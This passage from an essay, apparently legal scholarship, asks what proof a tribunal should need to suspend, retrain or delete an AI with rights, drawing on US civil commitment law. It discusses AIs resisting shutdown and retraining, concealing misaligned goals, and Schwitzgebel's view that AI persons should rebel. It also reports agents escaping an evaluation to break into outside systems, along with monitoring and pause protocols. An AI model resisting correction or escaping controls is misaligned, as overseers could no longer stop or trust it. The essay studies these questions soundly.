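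An authority can also change what a system has access to. Alexander and Simon accept that the state must use the least restrictive means that works, so if disconnecting an AI from the internet removed the danger, the board could not justify suspending it. The second finding should therefore require proof that no milder measure would be enough. The Texas jury similarly had to find that Addington required hospitalisation, not only that he was dangerous.

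A board can have firm proof of each finding without having firm proof that both are true. If it thinks each is 80 per cent likely, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 64 per cent. Commitment law has the same problem, since Addington's jury answered its questions separately. The problem is smaller if the board is nearly sure of one finding. If it is 95 per cent confident of the AI's capability and access, and 80 per cent confident of its misalignment, the chance that both are true is 76 per cent. A tribunal that wants clear and convincing evidence of danger should probably ask whether both findings are true together, as well as whether each is true.

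### How well Addington's reasons fit an AI

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the preponderance standard mainly because of how seriously commitment affects the patient. If suspension affects an AI less seriously, a lower standard might be acceptable. The Court also gave several reasons for not requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Where those reasons don't apply to an AI, the standard should be higher.

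#### Liberty and stigma

A suspended AI loses liberty, as a committed patient does, but it is hard to say how much. If suspension is no worse than dreamless sleep, as Alexander and Simon think, a month of it is a much smaller loss than a month on a locked ward, which supports a lower standard of proof.

A patient on a locked ward can still see visitors, write letters and help a lawyer prepare the case, while a suspended AI can do none of this. The harm from its lapsed projects also grows with time. The argument for a lower standard is therefore strongest for a short pause and weakens each time the board renews the suspension.

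Stigma would probably harm a suspended AI too, mainly economically. Once restored, it would need to find people willing to use it or trade with it after a board had declared it misaligned. Salib and Goldstein note that many copies of one system, if they share the same goals and can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. A finding against one copy would then discredit the others, and perhaps lead the authority to suspend them all. This risk to other copies has no equivalent for human patients and is a reason to require more proof.

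#### Later correction of mistakes

Burger argued that hospital staff, family and friends can help to correct a wrongful commitment. That argument largely fails for a suspended AI, because observers have no behaviour to reassess.

The scheme has partial substitutes. The designated agent takes the place of family and friends, and reviews recur without a petition. But the review that Alexander and Simon describe in most detail is meant to determine whether new techniques could cure the misalignment, on the assumption that the AI was misaligned in the first place. An AI that was never misaligned could stay suspended because no technique had been shown to cure it.

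The board could avoid this by reopening the original finding at each review and letting the agent's own experts examine the stored weights or run the system in isolation. Correcting a mistake might then be even easier than in a hospital, since the AI's weights and state do not deteriorate while it waits. Without such a rule, this premise fails, which is a reason to demand more proof at the start.

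#### Whether release helps the AI

Burger's claim that release does little for a seriously ill person doesn't apply to most AIs, because a system with dangerous goals presumably achieves more of those goals if it keeps running.

There is an exception if an AI promises to report itself, as the scheme requires, and later drifts towards goals it would earlier have rejected. Suspension would then serve the values it held when it made the promise, much as treatment may serve what a patient wanted before becoming ill. A tribunal might give some weight to that promise, but it could not do so for a system that had bad goals all along and passed the test for personhood by concealing them.

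Apart from that exception, this premise fails, which removes one of Burger's reasons for not requiring the criminal standard and makes the argument depend more on public safety.

#### The purpose of the confinement

Texas confined patients only to treat them, and Burger distinguished this from punishment. A preventive suspension can have the same character, with retraining as the treatment, if the board keeps it separate from the trial that would follow actual harm. But if nobody knows how to retrain the system safely, suspension becomes detention to protect others. The proposed duty to fund research therefore matters for the standard of proof as well as for the AI's prospects, because a state that made no effort to treat its patients could hardly use treatment to justify a lower standard of proof.

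Developers may also have a commercial motive to seek suspension. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company has strong incentives to turn off even a moderately misaligned system, because a better replacement earns more. To avoid the cost of running an obsolete AI, a developer could claim that it is dangerous. The analogy with civil commitment is therefore stronger if a public authority brings the case. Developers would still supply much of the evidence, so the board would have reason to ask what they stood to gain.

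#### Dependence on experts

Burger's longest argument, that expert judgement is fallible, applies best to AI, because an AI's goals are also a matter of interpretation. Alexander and Simon describe mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as still in its infancy. Under their scheme, one of the main experts would be another AI, and the board would have to decide how far to trust its interpretation.

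This is an argument against requiring the criminal standard, because a tribunal that applied it strictly might never suspend a system until the system had caused harm. But the argument depends on the current state of the science, and engineers can study an AI in ways that a psychiatrist can't study a patient. They can copy a system, run it repeatedly under the same conditions and inspect every number in it. If these methods became reliable, proof beyond reasonable doubt might be achievable, and this would no longer be a reason to prefer the middle standard.

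The strongest case for clear and convincing evidence is that the two main reasons for the standard in Addington v. Texas (1979), the loss of liberty and the uncertainty of expert judgement, both apply reasonably well to AI suspension for now. Other premises of the decision do not carry over. The absence of suffering favours a lower standard, whereas the difficulty of discovering mistakes and the lack of any benefit to the AI favour a higher one. This comparison makes the middle standard a sensible starting point but does not rule out the alternatives, especially if an AI could do far more damage than any patient.

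### Whether fair hearings would make AIs easier to switch off

The argument so far has been about what the government owes the AI, but fair treatment could also make humans safer. Alexander and Simon predict that it would make shutdown easier. They point out that safety researchers worry less about legal permission to switch off a capable AI than about whether the AI will let anyone do it. They compare stopping a hostile system to defusing a minefield in a hailstorm, which requires no legal paperwork but is harder than bringing in a cooperative suspect.

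The argument draws on the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. As Alexander and Simon describe it, a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. A credible legal guarantee reduces that expected loss if it ensures that suspension is reversible and time-limited, preserves the system's state, and leads to a review after a stated interval. The system then plausibly loses less by accepting suspension than by resisting it.

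The standard of proof affects this calculation by changing the AI's chance of losing the hearing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deletion would harm a system by 100 units and resisting would harm it by 40 on average, counting the risk of failure. A system that expects deletion will resist. If the board can only suspend it, and suspension would harm it by 20, the system will cooperate even if it is certain to lose, so the standard of proof makes no difference. If suspension would harm it by 60, perhaps because its projects would collapse while it was suspended, it will cooperate only if it thinks its chance of losing is below two in three. A harmless system with some suspicious test results might expect to lose under preponderance of the evidence but win under clear and convincing evidence, in which case the higher standard makes it cooperate.

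A system that really is dangerous has less reason to cooperate. If the board is accurate, such a system should expect to lose under any standard the evidence can meet. Raising the standard makes it more cooperative only by improving its chance of wrongful release, which is a bad way to get cooperation. It may also expect to be retrained, and an AI that pursues its current goals has a reason to resist having them replaced. Alexander and Simon concede part of this, since they expect the "essentially unalignable" systems that probably would not qualify as persons to resist an off-switch. Their guarantee is therefore likely to work best on AIs that have the least need to be suspended.

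That is still useful. A monitor that disables AIs based on risk indicators will sometimes disable harmless ones, and a harmless AI that resists out of fear could also do damage. If harmless AIs cooperated, the remaining resisters would also be easier to identify. But these benefits come from the whole guarantee, and the standard of proof probably contributes less to them than the promise not to delete.

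### Why a right against shutdown may be fragile

Salib and Goldstein also want rights for AI to protect people, and they agree that threats will not work, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to fear from a legal penalty. But they doubt that "basic negative rights", such as a right not to be needlessly turned off, deleted or reprogrammed, would reliably prevent conflict.

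The paper models the problem as a game between humans and AIs. Without rights, each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutdown, retraining or total control. With basic negative rights, the humans' hostile move is instead to exploit the AIs by making them work mostly for human goals, and the AIs can attack or obey. The table lists the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second. In the last column, a one-sided attack is worth less to whoever carries it out.

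| What each side does | No rights | Basic negative rights | No rights, less profitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs attack; humans attack or exploit | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| AIs attack; humans ignore | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 3,999 / 0 |
| AIs ignore or obey; humans attack or exploit | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 3,999 |
| AIs ignore or obey; humans ignore | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

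Without rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking gives 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side doesn't, attacking gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

The right changes only the third row, where it transfers 1,500 from humans to AIs because the law now protects the AIs from the worst treatment. When humans exploit them, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by ignoring them, so they exploit. The outcome is stable and nobody attacks. Oddly, this safety depends on exploitation, because the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking if humans left them alone.

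The right also works only within a narrow range of payoffs. The transfer must exceed 1,000, or the AIs will attack. It must also leave the humans with more than 3,000, or they will not keep to the arrangement. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer satisfies both conditions, so the right fails even though the game without rights is still a prisoner's dilemma.

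The other weakness is credibility. The right burdens humans, so AIs will expect them to withdraw it when the burden becomes heavy. Humans will be more tempted to do so if they expect AIs to become more powerful, because the stronger side has a reason to strike before it loses its advantage. Once the AIs expect humans to break the promise, their best move is again to attack, and humans anticipate this and attack too.

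It is unclear how much this weakens the case for a demanding hearing, because the numbers are illustrative and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their conclusions are sensitive to the payoffs in the original game. Their model also has no move for a suspension that a tribunal can lift. They expect each side to seek permanent victory, because setting the other side back temporarily invites retaliation. Alexander and Simon would dispute that, since their guarantee is meant to make a temporary loss tolerable.

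A right to a fair hearing is also less of a pure transfer from humans to AIs than a right against exploitation. Burger observed that Texas gains nothing by confining people who are not ill or not dangerous. Humans likewise lose little when a tribunal refuses to suspend a harmless and useful AI. A high standard harms them mainly when it lets a dangerous system go. If that rarely happened, people would have less reason to abandon the standard, and AIs would have more reason to trust that it will last. This reply weakens as the standard rises, because a higher standard lets more dangerous systems go.

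The legal source of the standard also matters. According to Alexander and Simon, a companion paper argues that only the rights of natural persons, which no state may revoke, might reliably produce cooperation when survival is at stake. A constitutional minimum like the one in *Addington* is harder to repeal than a statute, which should make it somewhat more believable. But courts can overrule their precedents, and a frightened government might act without waiting for them to do so.

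Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Trade benefits both sides, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a one-sided attack. They do not promise peace even then, because both sides might still attack if each expects the other to.

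Their proposal needs a rule about suspension too. An AI that an authority can switch off on slight evidence cannot reliably perform its contracts. Its customers would have their own reason to want firm proof before a suspension, because a wrongful one would deprive them of a service they had paid for.

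## The case for proof beyond reasonable doubt

Before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Addington* in 1979, several courts had already required proof beyond reasonable doubt to commit a person to a mental hospital. They included courts in the District of Columbia (*In re Hodes*, 1974), Minnesota (*Lausche v. Commissioner of Public Welfare*, 1974), Oregon, New Hampshire and Massachusetts, and federal courts in Wisconsin and Hawaii. If those courts were right about patients, *Addington*'s clear and convincing evidence standard is a doubtful model for suspending a rights-bearing AI.

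### New Hampshire and Massachusetts

In *Proctor v. Butler* (1977), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire considered the commitments of two men. Edward Butler, upset by news of his brother's failing health, asked to be admitted to the state hospital and then became disorderly. In the police car he allegedly threatened to take an officer's gun and shoot someone so that the state would bring back the death penalty. Louis Zuccaro believed that creatures of the night were after him, though he told a psychiatrist that his behaviour had been a joke. A probate judge refused to apply the criminal standard of proof and committed Butler for up to ninety days and Zuccaro for up to four months.

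Justice Bois, writing for the court, reversed both orders. He found a patient's loss of liberty and stigma fully comparable to a convict's. He reasoned that treatment is no consolation to someone who never needed it, and that even a few months matter a great deal to a person confined by mistake. He relied on *Winship*, the delinquency ruling that Addington's lawyer later used, for the principle that a state cannot avoid the criminal standard by calling a proceeding civil.

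Justice Braucher reached the criminal standard by a different argument in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Superintendent of Worcester State Hospital v. Hagberg* (1978). Laura Hagberg was seventy and had an organic brain syndrome. A nursing home would have suited her, but none was available. A district judge committed her for up to six months on clear and convincing proof. Braucher did not try to measure her loss precisely against anyone else's. Massachusetts already required the criminal standard before committing a "sexually dangerous person" under a similar statute, and he doubted that courts needed three standards when two seemed enough. Massachusetts judges had sometimes treated clear and convincing proof as equal to the criminal standard and sometimes as weaker, and in 1977 one of them had complained that even an appeals court could hardly define it.

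Anyone drafting a law for AI could borrow this reason to skip the middle standard, but it supports having only two standards and does not help choose between them. Braucher could adopt the criminal standard because both sides in *Hagberg* agreed that preponderance of the evidence was too low.

### Rein's criticism of Addington

In *Clear but Unconvincing*, published in 2021 when she was a law student, Rachel Rein argues that the justices should have required every state to use the criminal standard. Her first argument is about liberty. Patients live behind locked doors, and staff decide when they eat and where they sleep. After release, stigma and learned passivity can keep them from finding work or forming relationships.

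She takes *Addington* to mean that patients lose less liberty than prisoners do, which is not quite what Burger said. He relied on the purpose of the confinement, which was treatment, and on the chance of correcting a mistake. Evidence that a ward feels like a prison is therefore only a partial reply to his argument, although it makes it harder to accept without proof that patients are there for treatment.

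Her second argument is that easy commitment defeats the state's own aims. Doctors may sedate patients to keep them quiet, staff and other patients assault some of them, and a few die. She thinks hospitals then discharge traumatised people with worse symptoms, some of whom commit crimes, but she concedes that data on crime by former patients is lacking. This argument depends on how hospitals treat people, so it has no obvious counterpart for an AI that experiences nothing while it is off, unless the authority retrains the AI by force.

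### Whether weak evidence justifies less proof

Third, Rein disputes Burger's argument that psychiatric diagnosis is too fallible for the state to meet the criminal standard. Two years earlier, New Hampshire had likewise told the court that nobody can predict dangerousness and that it was unreasonable to demand proof the state could not supply. Bois answered that the state only had to prove "a potentially serious likelihood" of danger, and that past conduct and mental disability together could sometimes establish this beyond reasonable doubt.

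He also doubted that the difficulty was relevant. He thought the standard depends on how much a person stands to lose, and he quoted a 1975 California ruling that the law does not relax its standard because the evidence is weak. He thought conflicting experts and speculative predictions were, if anything, a reason for more care. Federal appeals judges in Washington had reasoned similarly in *In Re John Ballay* (1973), calling a higher burden a suitable way to reduce errors caused by the difficulties of psychiatry.

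Rein adds that courts should leave the unreliability of psychiatry to researchers and legislators, who could develop better risk scales or require several experts to agree before a commitment. She also points out that criminal juries already apply the criminal standard to shaky expert evidence, such as bite marks and burn patterns. This suggests that jurors can use the standard with such evidence, but it is a troubling example for her to rely on, because the evidence was bad and courts accepted it anyway.

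Burger answered that the Constitution does not require a standard that might completely defeat a legitimate purpose. Whether this meets the objection depends on a step that Justice David Souter, who had been on the losing side in *Proctor* as attorney general, identified in the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *In re Sanborn* (1988). Souter explained that Burger first rejected the comparison between commitment and imprisonment, because a patient has a better chance of release and a genuine need for care. Burger could treat uncertain diagnosis as a reason against the criminal standard only because he had taken this step. Bois had accepted the comparison, so for him the same uncertainty counted against the state.

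Souter's account seems right, and it means that the fallibility argument cannot by itself determine what the standard should be. Any fixed standard already accounts for weak evidence, since weak evidence leaves the tribunal less sure and the state loses more often. Lowering the standard cancels that effect, which makes sense only if the wrongful releases it prevents would be worse than the wrongful commitments it causes. Raising the standard also needs a justification, most plausibly that tribunals trust experts too much, and Rein does cite evidence that doctors overpredict danger.

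The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted an inference that conflicts with Burger's. *Heller v. Doe* (1993) concerned a Kentucky law that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to commit people with mental illness, but only clear and convincing evidence to commit people with intellectual disabilities. People in the second group argued that the difference denied them equal protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy upheld it for a narrow majority. He reasoned in part that intellectual disability is easier to diagnose, because it appears before adulthood and leaves years of records, so a higher standard for mental illness would tend to equalise the risk of a mistaken diagnosis between the two groups.

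So Kennedy treated difficult diagnosis as a reason for a state to demand more proof, while Burger had treated it as a reason not to require states to use the highest standard. Souter argued in dissent that the difficulty of proof cited in *Addington* could at most justify a lower standard for mental illness, the harder condition to prove.

The two rulings are formally consistent. *Addington* sets the minimum proof the Constitution requires, whereas in *Heller* the justices applied a very lenient test, asking only whether Kentucky had a rational basis for its choice. But the reasons conflict, and an AI tribunal would have to choose between them. Because engineers can test an AI's capabilities more easily than its goals, Kennedy's reasoning would support a higher standard for misalignment than for capability, while Burger's would caution against setting the standard for misalignment too high.

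### Whether a state can meet the criminal standard

Massachusetts still uses the criminal standard. CPCS's *Mental Health Proceedings in Massachusetts* (2020), a manual for lawyers, explains that a court must find the criteria for commitment beyond reasonable doubt, with exceptions that include commitments for observation. In *Commonwealth v. Nieves* (2006), the Supreme Judicial Court applied the same standard to the prediction that a mental abnormality or personality disorder makes someone likely to commit sexual offences if not confined.

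Hospitals sometimes fail to meet this standard. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Civil practice* (2026) reports that in April an appeals court vacated the commitment of a man, C.B., because Bridgewater State Hospital had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he was likely to cause serious harm outside its strict security. The hospital may have had good evidence that he was ill, but it also had to justify that level of confinement. Bois had been more lenient and did not require the state to prove beyond reasonable doubt that no milder treatment was available.

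So Burger was probably wrong to suspect that no state could meet the criminal standard. The Massachusetts cases do not show how many dangerous people go free because of the standard or how strictly judges apply it.

Bois's point about likelihood largely explains why the standard is workable, but it also means the standard protects patients less. Suppose a state proves beyond any doubt that each of 100 patients has a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. If the statute counts that as a serious likelihood, a court can commit all 100, although about 70 of them would not have seriously injured anyone. The criminal standard protects patients from mistakes about the size of the risk, but the statute sets how much risk is enough to commit them.

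New Hampshire eventually stopped requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for civil commitment. Allen Sanborn told police that he had pushed his uncle into a well during a fight and had tried to burn the body. He was unfit to stand trial for murder, so the state asked a probate judge to commit him. Three psychiatrists testified that he was mentally ill and dangerous, while a psychologist attributed his condition mainly to intellectual disability and epilepsy. The judge excluded the admissions, accepted the psychologist's view, and found that the state had not proved danger beyond reasonable doubt. Justice Souter and his colleagues on the state supreme court ordered a new hearing, with the admissions included and a lower standard of proof.

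In 1984 voters had amended the state constitution to make clear and convincing evidence the standard for committing people acquitted by reason of insanity, and the judges saw no basis for treating other patients differently. They did not conclude that *Proctor* had been badly reasoned. Two years before the vote, the court had told the state senate that it was not persuaded that clear and convincing evidence protected liberty well enough. A very high standard for suspending AI systems could be just as vulnerable to a change in public opinion, especially after an accident.

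### Deletion

Alexander and Simon would require the most of the government when it tries an AI for serious harm the AI has already caused, where the punishment could include permanent alteration or deletion. They equate deletion with the death penalty and want the same standards for it, which in American law would include proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They leave open whether deletion would be ethical even for an AI that failed to report its own dangerous tendencies and then caused harm.

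Chief Justice Burger's reasons in Addington for requiring less proof to commit a psychiatric patient than to convict a criminal defendant do not apply to a trial that could end in an AI's deletion as punishment. The tribunal would ask whether the AI did a particular act, and activity records might well show whether it did. Nobody could correct a mistaken deletion later, either.

Deletion before any harm has occurred is harder to judge, because the authority would again have to rely on predictions. But the criminal standard adds little risk to the public here, because an authority that cannot meet it can still keep the AI suspended on less proof. An exception might arise if thieves could steal the stored weights and restart the system, since suspension would leave that danger in place. After *Santosky*, the parental rights case, a legislature would probably have to enact the criminal standard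 for deletion, because the Constitution does not clearly require it.

Alexander and Simon quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel as holding that it is morally impermissible to delete a possible person "except in an emergency with other lives at stake". He has in mind systems whose personhood is open to reasonable disagreement. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) describes the dilemma they create. If we give such a system full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we refuse, we may commit a grievous wrong.

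One reply is that an AI's makers may end it because it owes its existence to them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza deny that this appreciably reduces our duties to an AI that is otherwise like us. Schwitzgebel (2025) imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine. The child might prefer that life to none, but Schwitzgebel expects readers to agree that the parents act wrongly.

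His rule defines when deletion is permissible, but not how strong the proof of its conditions must be. A tribunal applying it would also have to find that lives are at stake and that only deletion will save them. An authority that could suspend an AI would rarely be able to prove this, because suspension would usually end the emergency.

Schwitzgebel (2026) also argues, in the draft book *Humanlike*, that AI systems with humanlike moral standing should be able and inclined to rebel if mistreated. His 2025 paper applies this to resisting reprogramming and shutdown, by harmful means if the situation warrants it. If AI persons were built that way, resisting a shutdown order would be weak evidence of hostile goals, because a mistreated person would resist too. A tribunal should then require more evidence before inferring misalignment. A regulator could reply that an AI willing to use harmful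 means is dangerous whatever its motives, and Schwitzgebel himself accepts that most ethical rules allow trade-offs in extreme cases.

### Forced retraining

Alexander and Simon classify mandatory retraining as treatment when the aim is prevention, but they list permanent alteration among the possible punishments after a trial. An authority could therefore make much the same change to an AI under either name. If only punishment required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the authority would have a motive to call the change treatment, the kind of relabelling that *Winship* was meant to stop. Alexander and Simon note that Schwitzgebel calls such interference "brainwashing", and reply that some forms of education might change an AI's values without deserving that name. The law should prefer those forms wherever feasible.

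Permanently changing an AI's values against its will is arguably close to replacing one person with another, so the argument for the criminal standard is nearly as strong as it is for deletion. As with deletion, the public is safe if the proof falls short, because the AI can remain suspended. But a high standard could harm the AI if retraining is its only way out of suspension.

Two measures would reduce that problem. The AI could consent to retraining in advance or through its agent, and the authority would then not need to prove a case for imposing it. Engineers could also store the original weights and state before changing anything. Retraining would then be closer to suspending the original, although someone would still have to decide whether and when to restore it.

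### Suspension when the proof falls short

If a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion, it should in principle require the same proof. Nobody knows at the first hearing, however, whether a suspension will ever end. Lawmakers could raise the standard at each renewal, until the government had to meet the criminal standard after, say, ten years. But the evidence may not improve while the AI is inactive, and the board might then have to release a system that it still considered probably dangerous.

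The same problem arises if the criminal standard applies at the first hearing. The evidence about an AI's goals may be so uncertain that an authority can never meet the standard, and a dangerous system keeps running. Bois's reply to New Hampshire is weaker here because he expected courts to rely on past conduct, and the state's statute required specific recent acts. An AI that conceals its goals may have no such record. Experts may also disagree about how likely it is to cause harm, so even a "serious likelihood" would be open to reasonable doubt. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals partly because one offender can usually hurt only a limited number of people, which may not be true of an AI.

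In *Who Has Rights?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that an AI with real emotions would be entitled to rights, but that humans would keep the right to self-defence, which he suggests may be the most fundamental right. American law generally lets people defend themselves when they reasonably believe an attack is imminent, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison supports a short emergency quarantine better than a long suspension, because that right ends when the threat is no longer imminent.

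A defender of the criminal standard could accept quarantine on weak evidence and require proof beyond reasonable doubt only for any suspension that follows. This works if engineers can determine whether the AI is dangerous while it is in quarantine. If they cannot, the board must restart a system that it suspects, perhaps strongly, is dangerous. Lawmakers could avoid that by reducing what the authority has to prove, for example to a one per cent chance of catastrophe. The authority might then be able to meet the criminal standard against many harmless systems, and the standard would do little to protect them.

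## The case for less proof, or for making the AI's side prove safety

A board that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt may have to restart an AI it thinks is probably dangerous. Lawmakers could avoid that by leaving the burden of proof on the government and accepting weaker proof, at least for a time. Or they could move the burden, so that a suspect AI stays off until its developer or its legal agent shows it is safe. Courts have long accepted weaker proof in civil commitment cases. The closest model for moving the burden comes from AI companies, which have recently begun to require evidence of safety before they train or release their own systems.

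### Emergency holds

Under section 5150 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code, a police officer or an authorised clinician may take someone to a psychiatric facility on probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes the person dangerous or gravely disabled, which roughly means unable to meet basic needs. Probable cause is a reasonable belief based on specific facts, and the belief need not be more likely true than false. No judge has to approve the hold in advance, and it lasts at most 72 hours.

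Staff who want to keep the patient longer may certify them for up to fourteen more days of intensive treatment. A hearing officer then reviews the case, normally within four days, and still requires only probable cause. California demands much more proof for long confinement. A court may appoint a conservator for a gravely disabled person, and the conservator can then keep that person in a locked facility for a year at a time. In *Conservatorship of Roulet* (1979), the Supreme Court of California held that the state must first prove grave disability beyond a reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury.

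So a state that uses the criminal standard for long confinement can still act within minutes on much less proof. A wrongly held patient loses about three days, and clinicians gather evidence during the hold by watching and interviewing the patient. Three days of suspension would probably harm an AI less, if Alexander and Simon are right that it experiences nothing while suspended. But suspension would produce evidence only if engineers used the time to examine the stored system or run it in isolation, so lawmakers should probably base the time limit on how long that work takes instead of copying the 72 hours.

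OpenAI already uses something like an emergency hold on its own systems. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded afterwards. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

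This goes further than section 5150, which requires a police officer to have a reason to begin a hold, because OpenAI's staff need a reason not to pause the system. The stricter rule is easy to defend for a system that could do great damage before staff could meet, and a wrongful pause only delays OpenAI.

The same company's experience illustrates how the reason for a pause can change as the pause continues. In August 2026, because of an incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly to gather more evidence of alignment, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). With a rights-bearing AI, continuing a suspension for lack of such evidence would move the burden of proof from the government to the AI, possibly without anyone deciding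 that it should. With a fixed time limit, someone would have to make that decision openly.

### When the AI has already caused harm

The U.S. Supreme Court has allowed people who have already committed a crime to be confined indefinitely in a mental hospital on weaker proof than *Addington* requires. In September 1975 police in Washington, D.C., arrested a man named Jones for trying to steal a jacket from a department store, an offence that carried at most a year in prison. He pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity, the government did not contest the plea, and the court sent him to a mental hospital. At a hearing about ten weeks later, a hospital psychologist testified that his schizophrenia was still active and he was therefore dangerous. His lawyer presented no evidence, and he went back to the hospital.

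After more than a year in the hospital, Jones asked the court to release him or to commit him in the ordinary way, with a jury and clear and convincing proof from the government. He argued that his insanity verdict had not established that he was currently ill and dangerous, and that it rested only on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, five to four, in *Jones v. United States* (1983).

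Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, reasoned that the verdict established that Jones had committed a criminal act because of mental illness. Congress could reasonably infer from this that he was dangerous and still ill. Powell thought a proven crime was generally at least as persuasive as expert predictions at an ordinary commitment hearing. *Addington* had required more proof because a jury might commit someone who was merely odd, but a criminal act is by definition unacceptable, which removes that risk. There was also less reason to worry about error because Jones himself had raised and proved his insanity. A new commitment hearing after every such verdict would force the government to repeat much of the criminal trial.

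The argument applies fairly well to an AI that has already done serious harm. Suppose a trial establishes that an AI broke into a hospital network and disabled it. The suspension would then rest on more than a few strange outputs, so a legislature could reasonably let the board continue it on a preponderance of the evidence.

Powell relied on a court's finding, beyond reasonable doubt, that Jones had committed the act. The lower standard would therefore apply only after a trial, and a developer's incident report could not replace that trial. Powell also relied on Jones's own insanity plea. The equivalent for an AI would be admitting the act and blaming defective training. If the developer or the government made that claim over the AI's objection, one of Powell's two reasons for worrying less about error would not apply.

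The facts of the case are also a warning, since Jones had only tried to steal a jacket. Powell held that a non-violent property crime was enough to show he was dangerous, and that the maximum sentence did not limit the commitment because its purpose was treatment and protection, not punishment. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. If a statute treated such unauthorised access as a criminal act, an AI could be suspended indefinitely on a preponderance of the evidence for a nearly harmless act. A sensible statute would reserve the lower standard for serious harm.

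*Jones* also bears on the burden of proof. Under the District of Columbia's law, Jones had to prove that he was no longer ill or no longer dangerous to be released, both at his first hearing and at later ones every six months. Ordinary patients faced a similar rule. The government needed clear and convincing evidence to commit them, but a patient who asked a court for release after the first ninety days had to prove that he was fit to leave. American commitment law has therefore sometimes put the burden on the person confined, though only after the state had met it once.

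The justices later set a limit in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), holding that a state could not keep a man acquitted by reason of insanity in a mental hospital when he was no longer mentally ill, merely because he had not proved he was not dangerous. By analogy, a government that no longer claims an AI is misaligned could not keep it suspended just because the AI's agent cannot prove it harmless.

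### A lower threshold in European law

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators act against a model without proving that it is dangerous. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, for instance to investigate systemic risks (roughly, risks large enough to affect the whole Union). Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the company that provides the model to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level.

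"Concern" is a much weaker word than "proof". "Substantiated" presumably means that the concern must rest on evidence, but the Commission need not find that the risk is more likely than not to materialise. Article 93 applies even this standard only to measures that reduce risk. For restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, the next paragraph relies on the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The stronger measure therefore seems to have the vaguer threshold, although a court would probably read the two together and expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a safety fix.

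The Act regulates products, and its drafters had no reason to weigh a model's own interest in running. A recall also differs from suspension, because the company may still be able to run the model internally after taking it off the market. As a template for rights-bearing AIs, Article 93 is most useful for the early stage, when an authority has a worrying evaluation and needs time to find out more. The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company before it requests anything, and may make the company's promises binding. A similar step would suit an AI that offers to give up network access while engineers examine it.

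### A standard that rises with the consequences

Together, these rules create stages in which the government needs little proof for a short pause and progressively more for longer or more permanent measures. Alexander and Simon's proposal has similar stages, and the table shows one way to assign a standard of proof to each stage. The time limits are illustrative, and the three days and six months come from commitment law.

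| Stage | What the government must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | A published warning sign that nobody can promptly explain away | 3 days |
| Investigation | Probable cause to believe that the AI is misaligned and could do serious harm | 30 days |
| Continued suspension | Clear and convincing evidence of both, and that no milder measure would work | 6 months, renewable |
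| Continued suspension after a proven serious harm | The act beyond reasonable doubt, then continuing danger by a preponderance of the evidence | 6 months, renewable |
| Deletion or forced retraining | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Permanent |

The main advantage of this scheme is that the tribunal can require less proof for a three-day pause, which is a nuisance if the alarm is false, than for deletion, which is irreparable. Holding the hearing after the pause also addresses the worry that due process would slow everyone down in an emergency.

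This approach has at least two weak points. An authority could keep extending an emergency pause by restarting the AI for an hour and pausing it again on the same grounds, so each new pause should require new evidence. The more serious problem, which the criminal standard shares, is that the board must restart a system it was right to pause if the engineers have learned nothing decisive after thirty days. California accepts that outcome for patients, and some of the people it releases later hurt someone. Whether to accept it for an AI depends heavily on how much damage the AI could do, which the next section discusses.

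Renewing a suspension also requires a rule about who bears the burden of proof. The District of Columbia made patients prove they were fit to leave, while Alexander and Simon think the government may reasonably be required to justify each continuation. Their rule seems better for AIs, because a suspended AI cannot earn its release by behaving well.

### Leaving the AI off until someone shows that it is safe

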